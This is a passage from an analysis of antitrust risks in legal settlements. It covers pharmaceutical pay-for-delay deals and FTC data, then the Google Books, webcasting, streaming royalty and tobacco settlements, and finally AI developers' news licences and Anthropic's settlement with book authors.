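For years after *Actavis*, buyers who sued over these deals did badly at trial. In 2023 a jury cleared Gilead and Teva in a case over two HIV drugs, finding neither market power nor a payment. The buyers had alleged that Teva received $1 billion, and they sought $3.6 billion in damages. Wilson Sonsini's *Jury Finds Gilead and Teva Did Not Engage in an Anticompetitive Pay-for-Delay* counted it as the third verdict for defendants since *Actavis*, with none for plaintiffs.

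In May 2026, a jury awarded about $885 million to buyers who had sued Takeda over the constipation drug Amitiza. Bloomberg Law's *Takeda Antitrust Verdict Seen as Big Win in Generic-Drug Fight* (2026) called the verdict the first victory for private plaintiffs at a trial over a reverse payment. According to Katten's *885M IBS Drug Verdict Tests Pay for Delay Limits*, the jurors found that the payment took the form of an equal profit split and a declining royalty, and that Takeda had implicitly agreed not to launch its own generic.

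Takeda argued that without the settlement there would still be no generic Amitiza, because the patent runs until October 2027. The jury instead found that a generic would have arrived in April 2018, as A&O Shearman's *Amitiza Pay-for-Delay Verdict* reports. The verdict depended on reconstructing what would have happened without the deal, and many such cases fail at that step.

The Lipitor buyers lost on this point in August 2026. They had argued that Pfizer hid its payment to Ranbaxy in the settlement of a separate lawsuit over another drug, in which Ranbaxy paid only $1 million. The Third Circuit did not need to decide whether the deal was unlawful, because the buyers had not shown that the FDA would probably have approved Ranbaxy's copy at least one day earlier if the settlement had allowed it. The judges accepted that the agency would have tried to approve it earlier, but found no proof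 that it would have succeeded. Their opinion does not bind later panels, but it shows how a drug company can escape liability for reasons that have little to do with its settlement.

The FTC does not have to prove this kind of private loss, but it may not be able to recover the money. In the agency's later AndroGel case against AbbVie, the Third Circuit struck down an order to give up $448 million, according to Citeline's *AndroGel $448M Pay-For-Delay Disgorgement Spiked On Appeal*. In the same ruling, the court revived the FTC's claim over AbbVie's settlement with Teva.

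### What the FTC counted

In 2003, after the FTC found payments for delay in some earlier patent settlements, Congress required drug companies to report new ones. Since January 2004, companies have had ten days after signing to file a copy. In 2018 Congress extended the requirement to any related agreement the same companies sign within 30 days of the settlement, which makes it harder to hide a payment in a separate contract. The filings are confidential, but the FTC publishes summaries of them.

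The table's third column counts settlements in which the generic maker received explicit compensation and accepted some restriction on its sales. The last column leaves out those where the only compensation was legal fees below $7 million, which the FTC considers unlikely to cause concern. The figures come from the 2021 edition of the FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission*, and each year ends in September.

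| Year | All final settlements | Compensation and restricted entry | Excluding small legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 2008 | 66 | 16 | 15 |
| 2010 | 113 | 31 | 17 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 15 |
| 2014 | 160 | 21 | 11 |
| 2016 | 232 | 30 | 1 |
| 2018 | 245 | 38 | 2 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

The payments rose and fell as the law changed. FTC staff say the agency's lawsuits stopped them between 1999 and 2004. They returned after 2005, when appeals courts began to uphold them, and grew until 2012. They began to fall in the year to September 2013, most of which came before the Supreme Court ruled that June. A different appeals court had already declared such payments presumptively unlawful in 2012, and companies may also have become cautious once the Supreme Court took the case. Only ten of the 1,301 settlements that companies filed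 from 2016 to 2021 included explicit compensation beyond small legal fees.

Roberts's prediction that the ruling would discourage settlements did not come true. Companies filed more settlements in every year from 2014 to 2021 than in 2012. The ruling may still have prevented some, since the number of patent challenges may also have risen, but it did not stop companies from settling. The continued settlements also weaken an old defence of the payments, that the two sides could not reach agreement without them.

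The counts are weaker evidence of whether buyers are better off, because they record the terms of the deals, not how long patients wait. Some payments have also moved into forms that the FTC cannot classify from the documents alone. In 2021, 17 of the 199 settlements had terms that might be disguised payments. The agency warns that a deal with an explicit payment may be lawful and that one with only a possible payment may be a serious problem. The figures are also getting old. Wilson Sonsini's *Navigating Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements and Reverse Payments* (2025) notes that the agency did not publish its counts for 2018 to 2021 until January 2025.

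### How long the delay was, and what it cost

The best-known estimate of the delay comes from a 2010 FTC study of settlements filed from January 2004 to September 2009 that restricted generic entry. Staff measured the time from signing to the agreed entry date, using the earliest date when several firms had settled over one drug and giving more weight to drugs with larger sales. Settlements with a payment kept generics out nearly 17 months longer on average than settlements without one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

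A bigger concern than chance is that companies choose when to pay, and they may pay most readily for drugs whose patents have many years left. Those settlements would have later entry dates even without the payments. The study compared the two groups without adjusting for this, so the 17 months may include some delay that the payments did not cause.

Jones Day's *FTC Staff Report Criticizes Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements* (2010) raised a different objection, that the staff neither explained nor justified weighting by sales and that their report lacked the information needed to check its conclusions. The staff did explain that they weighted by sales because a month's delay costs buyers more when the drug sells more. This makes sense for measuring cost, but the weighting also lets a few top-selling drugs dominate the average.

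The staff then estimated how much the delay costs buyers each year. They started with $90 billion of yearly drug sales exposed to patent challenges, and assumed that 15 percent would reach a settlement each year and that 24 percent of those settlements would involve a payment. The affected sales come to about $3.2 billion. A year after generics arrive, they fill about 90 percent of prescriptions at prices about 85 percent lower, which saves buyers about 77 percent of their previous spending. Multiplying $3.2 billion by 77 percent and by 1.42 years of delay gives $3.5 billion a year.

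The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The staff got $0.6 billion with fewer settlements and a six-month delay, and $7.5 billion with more settlements and a delay of two and a half years. Their main estimate was also a forecast based on how companies behaved before *Actavis*. People still quote it, often as $35 billion over ten years, but it doesn't apply now that explicit payments have almost vanished.

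Robin Feldman, a law professor, estimated in *The Price Tag of "Pay-for-Delay"* (2021) that the deals cost between $6.2 billion and $37.1 billion a year, depending on the method. Even her lowest figure is well above the FTC's central one. Her range is wide because any estimate depends on when generics would have arrived without the deals, a difficulty the FTC staff also faced.

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of legislation, estimated that restricting the deals would cut the federal debt by almost $5 billion, according to the FTC. This estimate is smaller partly because it covers only the government's share of drug spending.

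Generic makers and their lawyers emphasize savings instead. FDA Law Blog quotes the IQVIA Institute, part of a health-data company, which calculated that patent settlements since *Actavis* have saved the health system $423 billion. Settlements that let a generic onto the market before the patent expires do save money compared with waiting for expiry. But that comparison treats every patent as valid, and FTC staff noted in 2010 that generic makers had won 73 percent of the patent cases that courts decided between 1992 and mid-2002. That rate probably overstates how often a typical challenge would succeed, because companies may have fought only the weakest patents to the end. Still, some of the challenges settled in the deals behind the $423 billion would surely have succeeded. The figure also covers all settlements, most of which involve no payment, so it does not show that payments save money.

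Stock prices avoid some of these problems because they reflect what investors think a settlement is worth. The economists Keith Drake, Martha Starr and Thomas McGuire examined 68 settlements made since 1993. The brand-name company's shares rose by an average of 6 percent at the announcement when there were signs of a payment to the generic maker, and did not move significantly otherwise.

Every settlement removes the risk and expense of a trial, so if investors were only relieved that a lawsuit had ended, shares should have risen in both groups. The bigger gain among companies that paid suggests that investors expected their monopolies to last longer than a trial would have allowed. The study is limited because investors have to guess the terms from a press release, and companies may save their payments for the drugs that matter most to their share price. The rise in share price also measures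 the company's gain, and buyers can lose more or less than that.

### Could a payment be harmless, or even helpful?

Some economists think that a strict rule against payments would block good settlements. Robert Willig and John Bigelow argued in 2004 that a payment can make a settlement possible when the challenger is too optimistic about its chances, or when one side knows more than the other. If the brand-name maker would otherwise win at trial, patients might get the generic sooner with the payment.

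We can check this with the drug from the earlier example, which earns its maker $100 million a year without a rival and $30 million a year with a rival that earns $20 million. The patent has ten years left and the trial costs nothing. The maker thinks it has an even chance of winning in court, so without a payment it will not accept entry before year five. The rival thinks its own chance of winning is 80 percent and will not wait beyond year two, so they cannot agree.

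A payment can close the gap, but only if the rival also agrees to wait longer. The earliest entry date both would accept is a little after year six, with a payment of $84 million. Buyers then get 3.8 years of competition. Patients would have been better off with a trial, which would have led to an average of five years of competition if the maker's estimate was right and eight if the rival's was.

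Elhauge and Krueger proved a general version of this. Under standard conditions, if the payment is larger than the maker's expected legal costs, the settlement keeps rivals out longer than the maker expected a trial to. If the two sides could not have settled without the payment, the settlement also keeps rivals out longer than the rival expected a trial to. The result does not apply to payments no larger than the legal costs saved, which are also the main exception in *Actavis*.

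Risk aversion is a better defence, since a cautious maker might pay its rival and still accept an entry date that leaves buyers no worse off. Breyer rejected this argument because the payment removes the risk of competition, and he thought that preventing competition was the harm. His answer seems too quick for a deal in which the rival enters as early as it would have, on average, after a trial. But a court cannot easily tell such a deal from a harmful one, since both include a large payment and an entry date before the patent expires. The Supreme Court allowed the company to justify its payment, and a company with a harmless reason for paying should have documents to prove it.

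These estimates would not help anyone work out what an AI licence costs consumers. FTC staff could estimate the cost of a month's delay because a generic is the same product as the drug it replaces, and because they had seen how far prices fell after earlier launches. Nobody can do that for a chatbot that a startup never built. The first challenger's 180 days of exclusivity also let one payment delay every other generic maker, whereas an AI developer that pays one newspaper still faces all the others, and may have encouraged them to make claims. Breyer's shortcut is also hard to apply to AI licences. A large payment to a generic maker looks suspicious because generic makers usually have no claim for damages, but an author whose book a developer copied does have one. The majority said it did not mean to disturb ordinary settlements in which someone with a claim accepts less than it is worth.

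## Earlier settlements in books, music and tobacco

Authors and publishers sued Google, record labels wanted money from internet radio, music publishers wanted a second royalty from streaming services, and American states sued cigarette makers. Unlike the generic drug makers, these challengers had no plans to enter the business they were challenging. Each dispute led to a deal that raised costs for companies that had not signed it, or would have if a judge had approved it.

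### Google Books

Google scanned library books to make their text searchable, and authors and publishers sued it for copying without permission. They sued as a class, so a few plaintiffs acted for everyone in the same position, and a settlement would bind every member who did not opt out. The parties agreed on a settlement before any court had ruled on fair use. As Lemley and Noti-Victor describe it, Google would have paid for the books it had scanned and shared future revenue with copyright owners through a new body, the Books Rights Registry. In return, the owners would have released their claims, and Google could have kept scanning, sold e-books and shown readers up to 20 percent of each book for free.

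Many books still in copyright are out of print, and some have owners nobody can find, so no company can buy a licence to them. The settlement would have given Google one anyway, because the missing owners were members of the class and would not have opted out. A rival could have got the same rights only by scanning the books itself, being sued in a class action and reaching the same settlement, which the plaintiffs would have had no duty to offer. Opponents told the court that Google would dominate book search and e-book sales and would in practice have exclusive access to out-of-print books.

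Scholars disagreed about this at the time. Randal Picker asked in the title of a 2009 article whether the settlement would create a new monopoly over orphan works, which are books whose owners can't be found. Pamela Samuelson worried about the subscriptions to these books that Google would sell to libraries. Einer Elhauge and Marina Lao defended the settlement, as did Lemley, who was acting for Google. Defenders argued that nobody was selling these books, so one seller would be better than none, and that a registry that tracked down owners would also help later companies seeking licences.

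The two sides disagreed partly because they were comparing the deal with different alternatives. Google's exclusive position would not have harmed readers if the books would otherwise have stayed in library basements. But if Congress might have opened orphan works to every seller, the settlement would have removed much of the pressure to do so, because the largest interested company would already have had what it wanted.

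In 2011 the judge refused to approve the settlement, mainly because many class members objected and the deal risked bypassing parts of copyright law without Congress's approval. He also shared some of the worries about competition. The lawsuit continued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the scanning was fair use, because the search tool gave people information about books and showed only short extracts. Lemley and Noti-Victor think that if AI developers win their own fair use cases, this ruling will be a large part of the reason.

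The settlement would have ended the case without a ruling on fair use. Another company building a book search engine would have had to argue fair use while its largest competitor was paying for a licence, and publishers could have cited that licence as proof of a licensing market. Google would have had few difficulties because the registry would already have been running.

The judge's decision is easy to praise now because Google went on to win on fair use. If it had lost, the public would have had neither the settlement nor the right to search the books. The gain in competition has still been modest. Lemley and Noti-Victor concede that the rivalry they hoped for did not fully appear, partly because Google still dominates search, although the ruling gave some legal cover to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. The public also lost the settlement's free 20 percent previews and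 its e-book shop. The fair use ruling does not let anyone sell books whose authors cannot be found, so Google never gained the monopoly that critics feared, but most of the books never became available either.

### Yahoo and internet radio

Since 1998, a statutory licence in American law has let internet radio stations play any recording without the record label's permission, as long as the listener cannot choose the song. The government sets the fee if stations and labels cannot agree on one. At first, a panel of arbitrators proposed the fee and the Librarian of Congress accepted or changed it. The statute required them to set the fee that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have negotiated, so contracts that stations had already signed were valuable evidence.

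The record industry prepared that evidence in advance. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Beethoven.com Llc. v. Librarian of Congress* (2005), the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) formed a committee of five major labels, which chose a "sweet spot" for the royalty and signed only deals that met it. The arbitrators found that this price was above the competitive level and that the buyers generally had other reasons to pay it. They rejected 25 of the RIAA's 26 contracts as guides to the market price and accepted only the one with Yahoo, which had made well over half of all transmissions the licence covered.

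Yahoo paid $1.25 million for its first 1.5 billion plays (a play is one song sent to one listener), or about 0.083 cents each. After that, it owed 0.05 cents per play for songs relayed from ordinary radio stations and 0.2 cents for songs on internet-only channels. According to the Copyright Office's *Determination of Reasonable Rates and Terms* (2002), these prices were so far apart because the RIAA wanted a high internet-only price to show the arbitrators, while Yahoo cared only about its total bill. About 90 percent of Yahoo's plays were relayed radio, so its average price at these rates was about 0.065 cents. An internet-only station would have paid about three times as much under the same contract. The deal, like some patent licences, combined a high visible price with a low real cost.

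The arbitrators saw that the internet-only price was artificially high but still recommended 0.14 cents for internet-only plays and 0.07 cents for relayed radio. The Librarian rejected the difference and set 0.07 cents for both, roughly the average of what Yahoo paid under its early and later terms. This fee was about five times what the webcasters had proposed and less than a fifth of what the RIAA had asked for.

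The larger problem for small stations was that the fee did not depend on their income. A station with an average audience of 1,000, playing 15 songs an hour around the clock, would owe about $92,000 a year even if it earned nothing. The webcasters had asked for the option of paying 3 percent of their revenue instead. The arbitrators said the request came too late. They also argued, reasonably, that many stations had almost no revenue, so the labels would have had to supply their music for almost nothing.

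Four days after the Librarian's decision, Mark Cuban explained the origin of the flat fee. Cuban had founded Broadcast.com, sold it to Yahoo for a reported $5.7 billion and helped put together the deal with the RIAA. According to the account in Radio World's *Comments About the CARP Rate Announcements* (2002), he had agreed to a high price per play to avoid paying a percentage of revenue, hoping that stations with little income would be unable to compete. He also planned to serve many listeners from a single stream and pay the royalty only once. Lemley and Noti-Victor quote him as saying that the deal "was designed so that there would be less competition".

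Companies rarely describe a motive like this in public, but Cuban's account has gaps. He had left before Yahoo signed, and in the longer quotation in *All we hear is radio gaga, radio googoo, radio blahblah*, he spoke only of the deal he had worked on, and his account applied only "if it resembles" the one the arbitrators used. Yahoo declined to comment, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo's Role In Webcasting Fees Attacked*. Stanford CIS (2003) mentions testimony to Congress in which a Yahoo executive, David Mandelbrot, complained that the deal was the wrong basis for the whole industry's rates, which would be odd if Yahoo had planned that result. The arbitrators also found a more ordinary motive, that Yahoo had accepted an inflated royalty to avoid the large share of arbitration costs it expected to bear.

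Whatever Yahoo intended, the small stations had no say in the fee. Companies that joined the arbitration had to share its costs. One company that could not afford its share asked to submit a written argument instead, but the panel refused. That company and several small webcasters went to court, where the judges held in 2005 that they could not challenge the fee because they had not taken part in the arbitration. The court also rejected everyone else's objections and upheld the fee, under a standard of review that required only a plausible explanation from the Librarian.

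Critics said at the time that the fee exceeded the industry's entire advertising revenue. SomaFM, a San Francisco station, stopped webcasting, and a firm that tracked online radio counted 4,557 stations worldwide, down from more than 5,700 in early 2001. But much of that decline probably came before the Librarian's decision, and the dot-com crash was closing other internet businesses too.

Congress stepped in within months. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Law* describes a failed bill to set aside the Librarian's decision and another to suspend the fees for six months, which led the two sides to negotiate. The Small Webcaster Settlement Act of 2002 let the labels' collecting agent agree on separate terms with small stations. As the Copyright Office (2002) noted in December, those terms had no precedential value in later proceedings, so they could not become a benchmark as the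 first deal had. Some small stations still objected, and a group called the Webcaster Alliance brought an antitrust suit against the RIAA over both agreements. Internet News' *RIAA Slapped with Antitrust Suit* reports the group's claim that the replacement had raised minimum fees fourfold.

### A second royalty for streaming

Services such as Spotify, where listeners choose the songs, have to deal with two copyrights in every track, one in the composition and one in the recording. The owner of the composition can charge for public performances, such as radio broadcasts, and can charge a separate fee, called a mechanical royalty, for copies, such as compact discs.

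A stream is plainly a performance, but it is much less clear that it is also a copy. The only copies are temporary ones on servers and listeners' devices, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether those count. Copyright owners said they did, and the streaming services could have contested this in court but did not. According to Lemley and Noti-Victor, some services apparently began paying royalties for both performances and copies as early as 2001. By 2008 the services were accepting the royalty for copies, known as the mechanical royalty, in official rate proceedings, although the judges who set the rates have noted that the law was unsettled.

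In 2016 and 2017, several small owners of compositions sued Spotify for mishandling the paperwork that mechanical licences required. Spotify replied that streaming does not involve the right to make copies, so there was nothing to license. Others in the industry were furious, because they had regarded that question as closed for ten years. Spotify dropped the argument, and most of the suits settled soon afterwards.

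Congress then settled the matter in the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which states that on-demand streams require a mechanical royalty. Copyright owners and existing services had negotiated much of the law, and services that did not exist yet could not take part. In return, the existing services no longer risked lawsuits for streaming songs whose owners nobody could find.

Lemley and Noti-Victor argue that the second royalty made it more expensive to start a streaming service, and note that few new ones have succeeded in the past decade. Apple, Google and Amazon can easily pay it, and Spotify has grown large enough to afford it. But this is the weakest of the four cases. The rate judges have sometimes set a combined rate that accounts for both royalties, and in those cases the second payment partly replaces the first. Lemley and Noti-Victor think total royalties would probably have been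 lower without the second one, but admit that the effect is hard to measure.

They also count the paperwork as a barrier to entry, and the 2018 law simplified it. If paperwork had been the main obstacle, new services should have found it easier to start after the law passed. A new service also has to license the recordings and compete with technology companies that can afford to lose money on music because it brings in customers for their other products. Those obstacles would exist even without mechanical royalties on streams. The money also went to songwriters and their publishers, so it was not wasted from their point of view.

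### The tobacco settlement

From the mid-1990s, American states sued the cigarette companies to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had spent on smoking-related illness. The companies had not lost any of these cases when they settled. Four states made separate deals worth $36.8 billion. The other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998, for $206 billion over 25 years.

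Defendants normally pay for past harm with a fixed sum or a fixed schedule of payments. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, explain that the cigarette companies' settlement payments instead fall when cigarette sales fall, so they work like a tax on each pack. The charge was about 33 cents a pack in the mid-2000s, or 40 cents including the four separate deals. It did not depend on a company's past sales, which had caused the costs the states were suing over.

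A company that owes a fixed sum cannot easily recover it by raising prices if its competitors owe nothing. If every pack carries the same charge, all the companies can raise prices together, and smokers pay most of it. But a new company, or an old one that had not signed, would have had a cost advantage of 33 cents a pack. To deal with this, the settlement pressed each state to pass an escrow law, which makes manufacturers outside the agreement set aside a similar amount for every pack they sell. They can get the money back after 25 years if nobody has established a claim against them by then. Even a company that had never misled anyone, or that had invented a harmless cigarette, would have to pay into escrow.

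The companies and a small group of attorneys general negotiated the agreement in secret. Viscusi and Hersch point out that neither potential entrants nor smokers had a representative, and that no state legislature ratified it. The states also had a continuing interest in the companies' sales, and the formula reduced what they received if the signatories lost market share to outsiders.

Several states borrowed against their future payments by selling bonds, which tied their finances more closely to the industry. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, to pay $10.2 billion in a smokers' class action, and the company needed a $12 billion bond to appeal. The bond requirement threatened the company's next payment to the states. The value of the states' tobacco bonds fell by 20 percent, and California cancelled a bond sale. The smokers' victory put state finances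 at risk for a while, though the Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

The agreement did constrain the companies. It banned outdoor advertisements, cartoons in cigarette advertising, marketing aimed at young people and payments for product placement in films, and it closed the industry's two main trade associations. It also left individual smokers free to sue, though the companies had sought protection from class actions and punitive damages. But new brands depend on advertising more than established ones do, so even the advertising restrictions may have helped the incumbents.

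Companies outside the agreement challenged the escrow laws in court. In *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010), two cigarette importers argued that New York's laws restrained trade in violation of the Sherman Act. A judge dismissed the antitrust claim in 2002 and the Second Circuit revived it in 2004, according to a later opinion on vLex, but the importers lost in 2010. The Second Circuit accepted that New York had acted on its own and had not authorized private companies to restrain trade, according to the opinion on FindLaw. It added that the laws would survive anyway under state action immunity, the doctrine that federal antitrust law does not override restraints a state imposes as its own policy. The Fifth Circuit (2010) rejected a similar challenge to Louisiana's law that August, and Courthouse News reported that many other appeals courts had done the same.

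A group of private companies could therefore use a settlement with the states to place a burden on outsiders that they could not lawfully have agreed to impose themselves. The evidence on whether this reduced competition is mixed. In 1997, five companies had 99.9 percent of American cigarette sales, and Philip Morris alone had 49.2 percent. In the abstract of *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, Viscusi and Hersch report no evident shift in the industry's concentration after the settlement. That is evidence against the claim that the settlement increased concentration, but there was hardly any room for an increase, and an effective barrier to outsiders would also have left market shares about the same. A writer for the Cato Institute argued that the escrow payments had turned the industry into a cartel, and disputed a newspaper report that small companies outside the agreement were competing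 hard with the large ones.

Ciliberto and Kuminoff (2010), in *Public Policy and Market Competition*, calculated that the settlement payments came to 44 cents a pack by 2002, including the separate state deals and money for lawyers and tobacco growers. Excluding increases in state and federal taxes, the average price had risen by more than a dollar since 1997. Using sales of 291 cigarette products in five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, from 1993 to 2002, they estimated how smokers respond to prices, then predicted what companies would charge if they competed and if they colluded. The predictions matched what smokers paid after the settlement only when they assumed that companies colluded and planned for future prices.

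This result depends on the assumption that the companies were selling at close to cost before the settlement. They may have been, since Philip Morris had started a price war in April 1993 by cutting the price of Marlboro by 40 cents. But price wars end for many reasons, so the timing alone cannot prove that the settlement ended this one. Ciliberto and Kuminoff suggest that the negotiations gave the companies an opportunity to agree on higher prices, but they have no direct evidence that the companies did so.

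Unlike with drugs, books and music, the public may be better off when people buy fewer cigarettes. Snyder (2007) reports an estimate that the settlement directly reduced smoking by 4 percent. In a country with tens of millions of smokers, that would prevent many early deaths. Washington Legal Foundation's *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* describes a brief in which the advocacy group defended the settlement as a reasonable response to a public health problem. The same argument can justify the escrow laws, because if outsiders could sell cigarettes 33 cents cheaper, some smokers would switch brands instead of quitting.

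But a higher price discourages smoking no matter who collects the money. If the states had simply taxed cigarettes by an extra dollar, smoking would have fallen by about as much, and the public would have received the whole dollar. Under the settlement, more than half of the increase went to the companies or their distributors. Jeremy Bulow, the Stanford economist whose views Snyder reports, thinks the settlement was poor policy and protected the tobacco companies. Its defenders can answer that no better tax was available, because Congress had tried and failed to pass a national tobacco deal in 1997 and 1998, and they may be right. But the states spent only 3.5 percent of the money they received up to 2005 on reducing tobacco use, and nearly a quarter on filling budget gaps.

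### The trouble with chosen cases

Lemley and Noti-Victor use the book, webcasting and streaming disputes as examples because they fit the theory of anticompetitive acquiescence, and the tobacco settlement is famous partly because so many people objected to it. These four cases are therefore not a random sample. There is no list of all the settlements that copyright owners and states made in the same years, so nobody can work out what share harmed outsiders.

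Outsiders could also learn an unusual amount about these cases. The class settlement needed a judge's approval, the arbitrators examined Yahoo's terms, Congress wrote the streaming royalty into a statute, and the states passed escrow laws. Each time, a public body turned a bargain between a few parties into a rule for everyone, or came close. Any such collection would miss confidential licences that raised a rival's costs, as well as the thousands of ordinary settlements that harmed no one.

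## The record of AI licences and settlements over news and books

The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and dozens of publishers have since made deals with AI developers. Almost all the contracts are secret, so outsiders rely on press releases, publishers' accounts and reporters' sources. Anthropic's settlement with book authors is an exception because it ended a class action, so its terms are in the public court record.

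### What news publishers have sold

OpenAI's best-known news licence is its May 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and The Times of London. The Journal valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years. The deal lets OpenAI show current and archived articles in ChatGPT's answers and use them to improve its products.

Part of that $250 million is credit for using OpenAI's technology. The credits cost OpenAI only the computing power the publisher uses, so the deal costs less than its headline price, as Yahoo's webcasting contract did. Software companies often pay partners in credits, so OpenAI may have had no strategic reason for doing so. But a plaintiff who wants to show what news is worth to a developer will cite the full $250 million.

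A news licence can let a developer train models on articles, show extracts to users, or fetch current coverage when someone asks about the news. Amazon's May 2025 licence from The New York Times covers training as well as summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year, close to 1 percent of the Times's revenue. The Washington Post's 2025 deal with OpenAI mainly covers showing summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT.

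Developers say training needs no permission, so deals for training are harder to explain without a plan to hurt competitors than deals for display and live access. Many contracts cover both kinds of use, and outsiders can't tell how much of the fee pays for each.

Later arrangements have moved towards paying for use. Microsoft opened a marketplace in February 2026 where publishers set their terms and earn money according to how much AI products use their articles. Google began paying for a live Associated Press feed for its Gemini chatbot in January 2025. In December 2025 it announced a pilot that pays publishers, including Der Spiegel, El País and The Guardian, to take part in AI features in Google News. Fees that rise with use are easier for entrants to bear than flat ones, but a startup benefits only if publishers offer it the same terms they offer Microsoft.

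### Who else can buy, and who is left out

Most of the known text deals don't work like Alcoa's contracts with the electric utilities. A comparable licence would have a newspaper sell its archive to one developer and promise to refuse everyone else. The Associated Press, by contrast, has sold to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and People Inc., a large magazine publisher, has deals with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Smaller developers can buy too. Mistral, a French company, licensed articles from the news agency Agence France-Presse in January 2025.

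An entrant therefore usually struggles with the price or with getting a publisher's attention. A publisher negotiating with a company that has hundreds of millions of users has a reason to deal with that company first. Publishers have also become stricter about free copying. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, but developers that collected publishers' text before then still have it.

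Small publishers have mostly been left out. OpenAI pays some publishers that work mainly in other languages than English, including Le Monde in France, Prisa in Spain, Axel Springer in Germany and Schibsted in Scandinavia, but these are among the largest in their countries. A local weekly, or a paper in a language with few paying chatbot users, has much less to offer, and its licence takes nearly as much lawyers' time as a big one. The nearly 400 local newspapers suing OpenAI and Microsoft are seeking payment through the courts instead. In 2024 the two companies offered local newsrooms in a few American cities up to $10 million in cash and credits, but these were grants for experimenting with AI, not licence fees.

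Being left out of licensing deals costs a local newspaper money, but it does not by itself protect incumbent AI firms, because an entrant can use an unlicensed local archive on the same legal terms as OpenAI. A licensing system that reaches only large publishers would still send most of the money to the publishers that already have the most readers and the best lawyers.

### Google's crawler

Google can get news in a way that its competitors can't. A crawler is a program that visits websites and copies their pages, and a website can use a text file to ask particular crawlers to stay away. OpenAI collects training text with a crawler called GPTBot, which a newspaper can block without losing any readers from Google. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages both for search results and for AI Overviews, the summaries it places above those results. A newspaper that blocks Googlebot to keep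 its pages out of AI Overviews therefore also disappears from Google Search.

Publishers say this lets Google take their work without paying, because they cannot refuse without losing much of their audience. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, sued Google over the practice in September 2025, and the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation in December.

Google replies that publishers already have a choice. Since 2023, a setting called Google-Extended has let a site keep its pages from being used to train Gemini models without affecting its place in search results. A site can also block Google from showing extracts, which keeps its text out of AI Overviews. Google also says that the summaries are part of search, and that people who click through from them tend to stay longer on the sites.

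Each of these controls has a drawback. Forbidding extracts also removes the preview text under an ordinary link, which makes readers less likely to click. In May 2025 a Google DeepMind executive testified in the US government's search antitrust case that Google's search division could still train on pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Summaries did not cause all of this large difference, because they appear more often for questions that a sentence can answer.

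In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews while staying in search, and Google said it was exploring such a control.

This advantage comes from Google's dominance in search, not from any deal, but it affects what the deals are worth. OpenAI has to either pay for text that Google gets as a by-product of search or risk a lawsuit, and a startup without a search engine faces the same choice with far less money. The things Google has paid for, such as a live feed, are ones Googlebot could not easily supply.

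### What Anthropic settled

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic downloaded books from the pirate sites Library Genesis, in June 2021, and Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. Judge William Alsup found that the training was lawful but the piracy was not. He then certified a class of copyright owners for the piracy claim alone and set a trial for December 2025.

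The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* noted that the class might have covered as many as seven million books, and that losing a case of that size could have bankrupted Anthropic. The final list had 482,460 works. A book qualified only if it had a standard catalogue number and its copyright was registered within five years of publication and early enough for statutory damages.

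Damages on that list would have come to about $72 billion at the legal maximum of $150,000 a book, and about $362 million at the $750 minimum. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a book before costs, which is about 2 percent of the maximum and four times the minimum.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) releases only claims over Anthropic's past copying, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including use in training. Owners kept every claim about what Claude writes and about anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. Under the agreement, the release is not a licence to download, scan or train on any copyrighted work. If Anthropic wants to use one of these books in a future model, it still needs permission or a fair use defence.

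Anthropic also had to destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, and certify in writing that it had. It could keep its scans of printed books. It did not have to alter or withdraw any model, and it stated in the agreement that the training data for its commercially released language models included no part of the pirated collections. If that is right, Anthropic paid authors for taking and storing their books, not for any use of them in Claude.

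The destruction clause also does not override any legal duty to preserve evidence. Authors who left the settlement are now suing Anthropic over the same downloads, so Anthropic may have to keep some of the files until those cases end.

### How the judge reviewed the deal

Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Federal rules required her to decide whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and adequate for the class, and free of collusion between the lawyers. Her reasoning is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

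She thought the authors had a strong case on the downloads but might still lose at trial. Even a win could have been fragile, since courts have asked whether enormous statutory damages for a large class violate the defendant's due process rights. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to overturn the class certification, and that request was ready for a decision when the parties settled. Money that owners don't claim cannot go back to Anthropic.

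By April 2026, copyright owners had filed claims for 91.3 percent of the listed books, compared with about 10 percent in a typical class action. Only 350 valid requests to leave the settlement arrived in time, covering 1,802 books.

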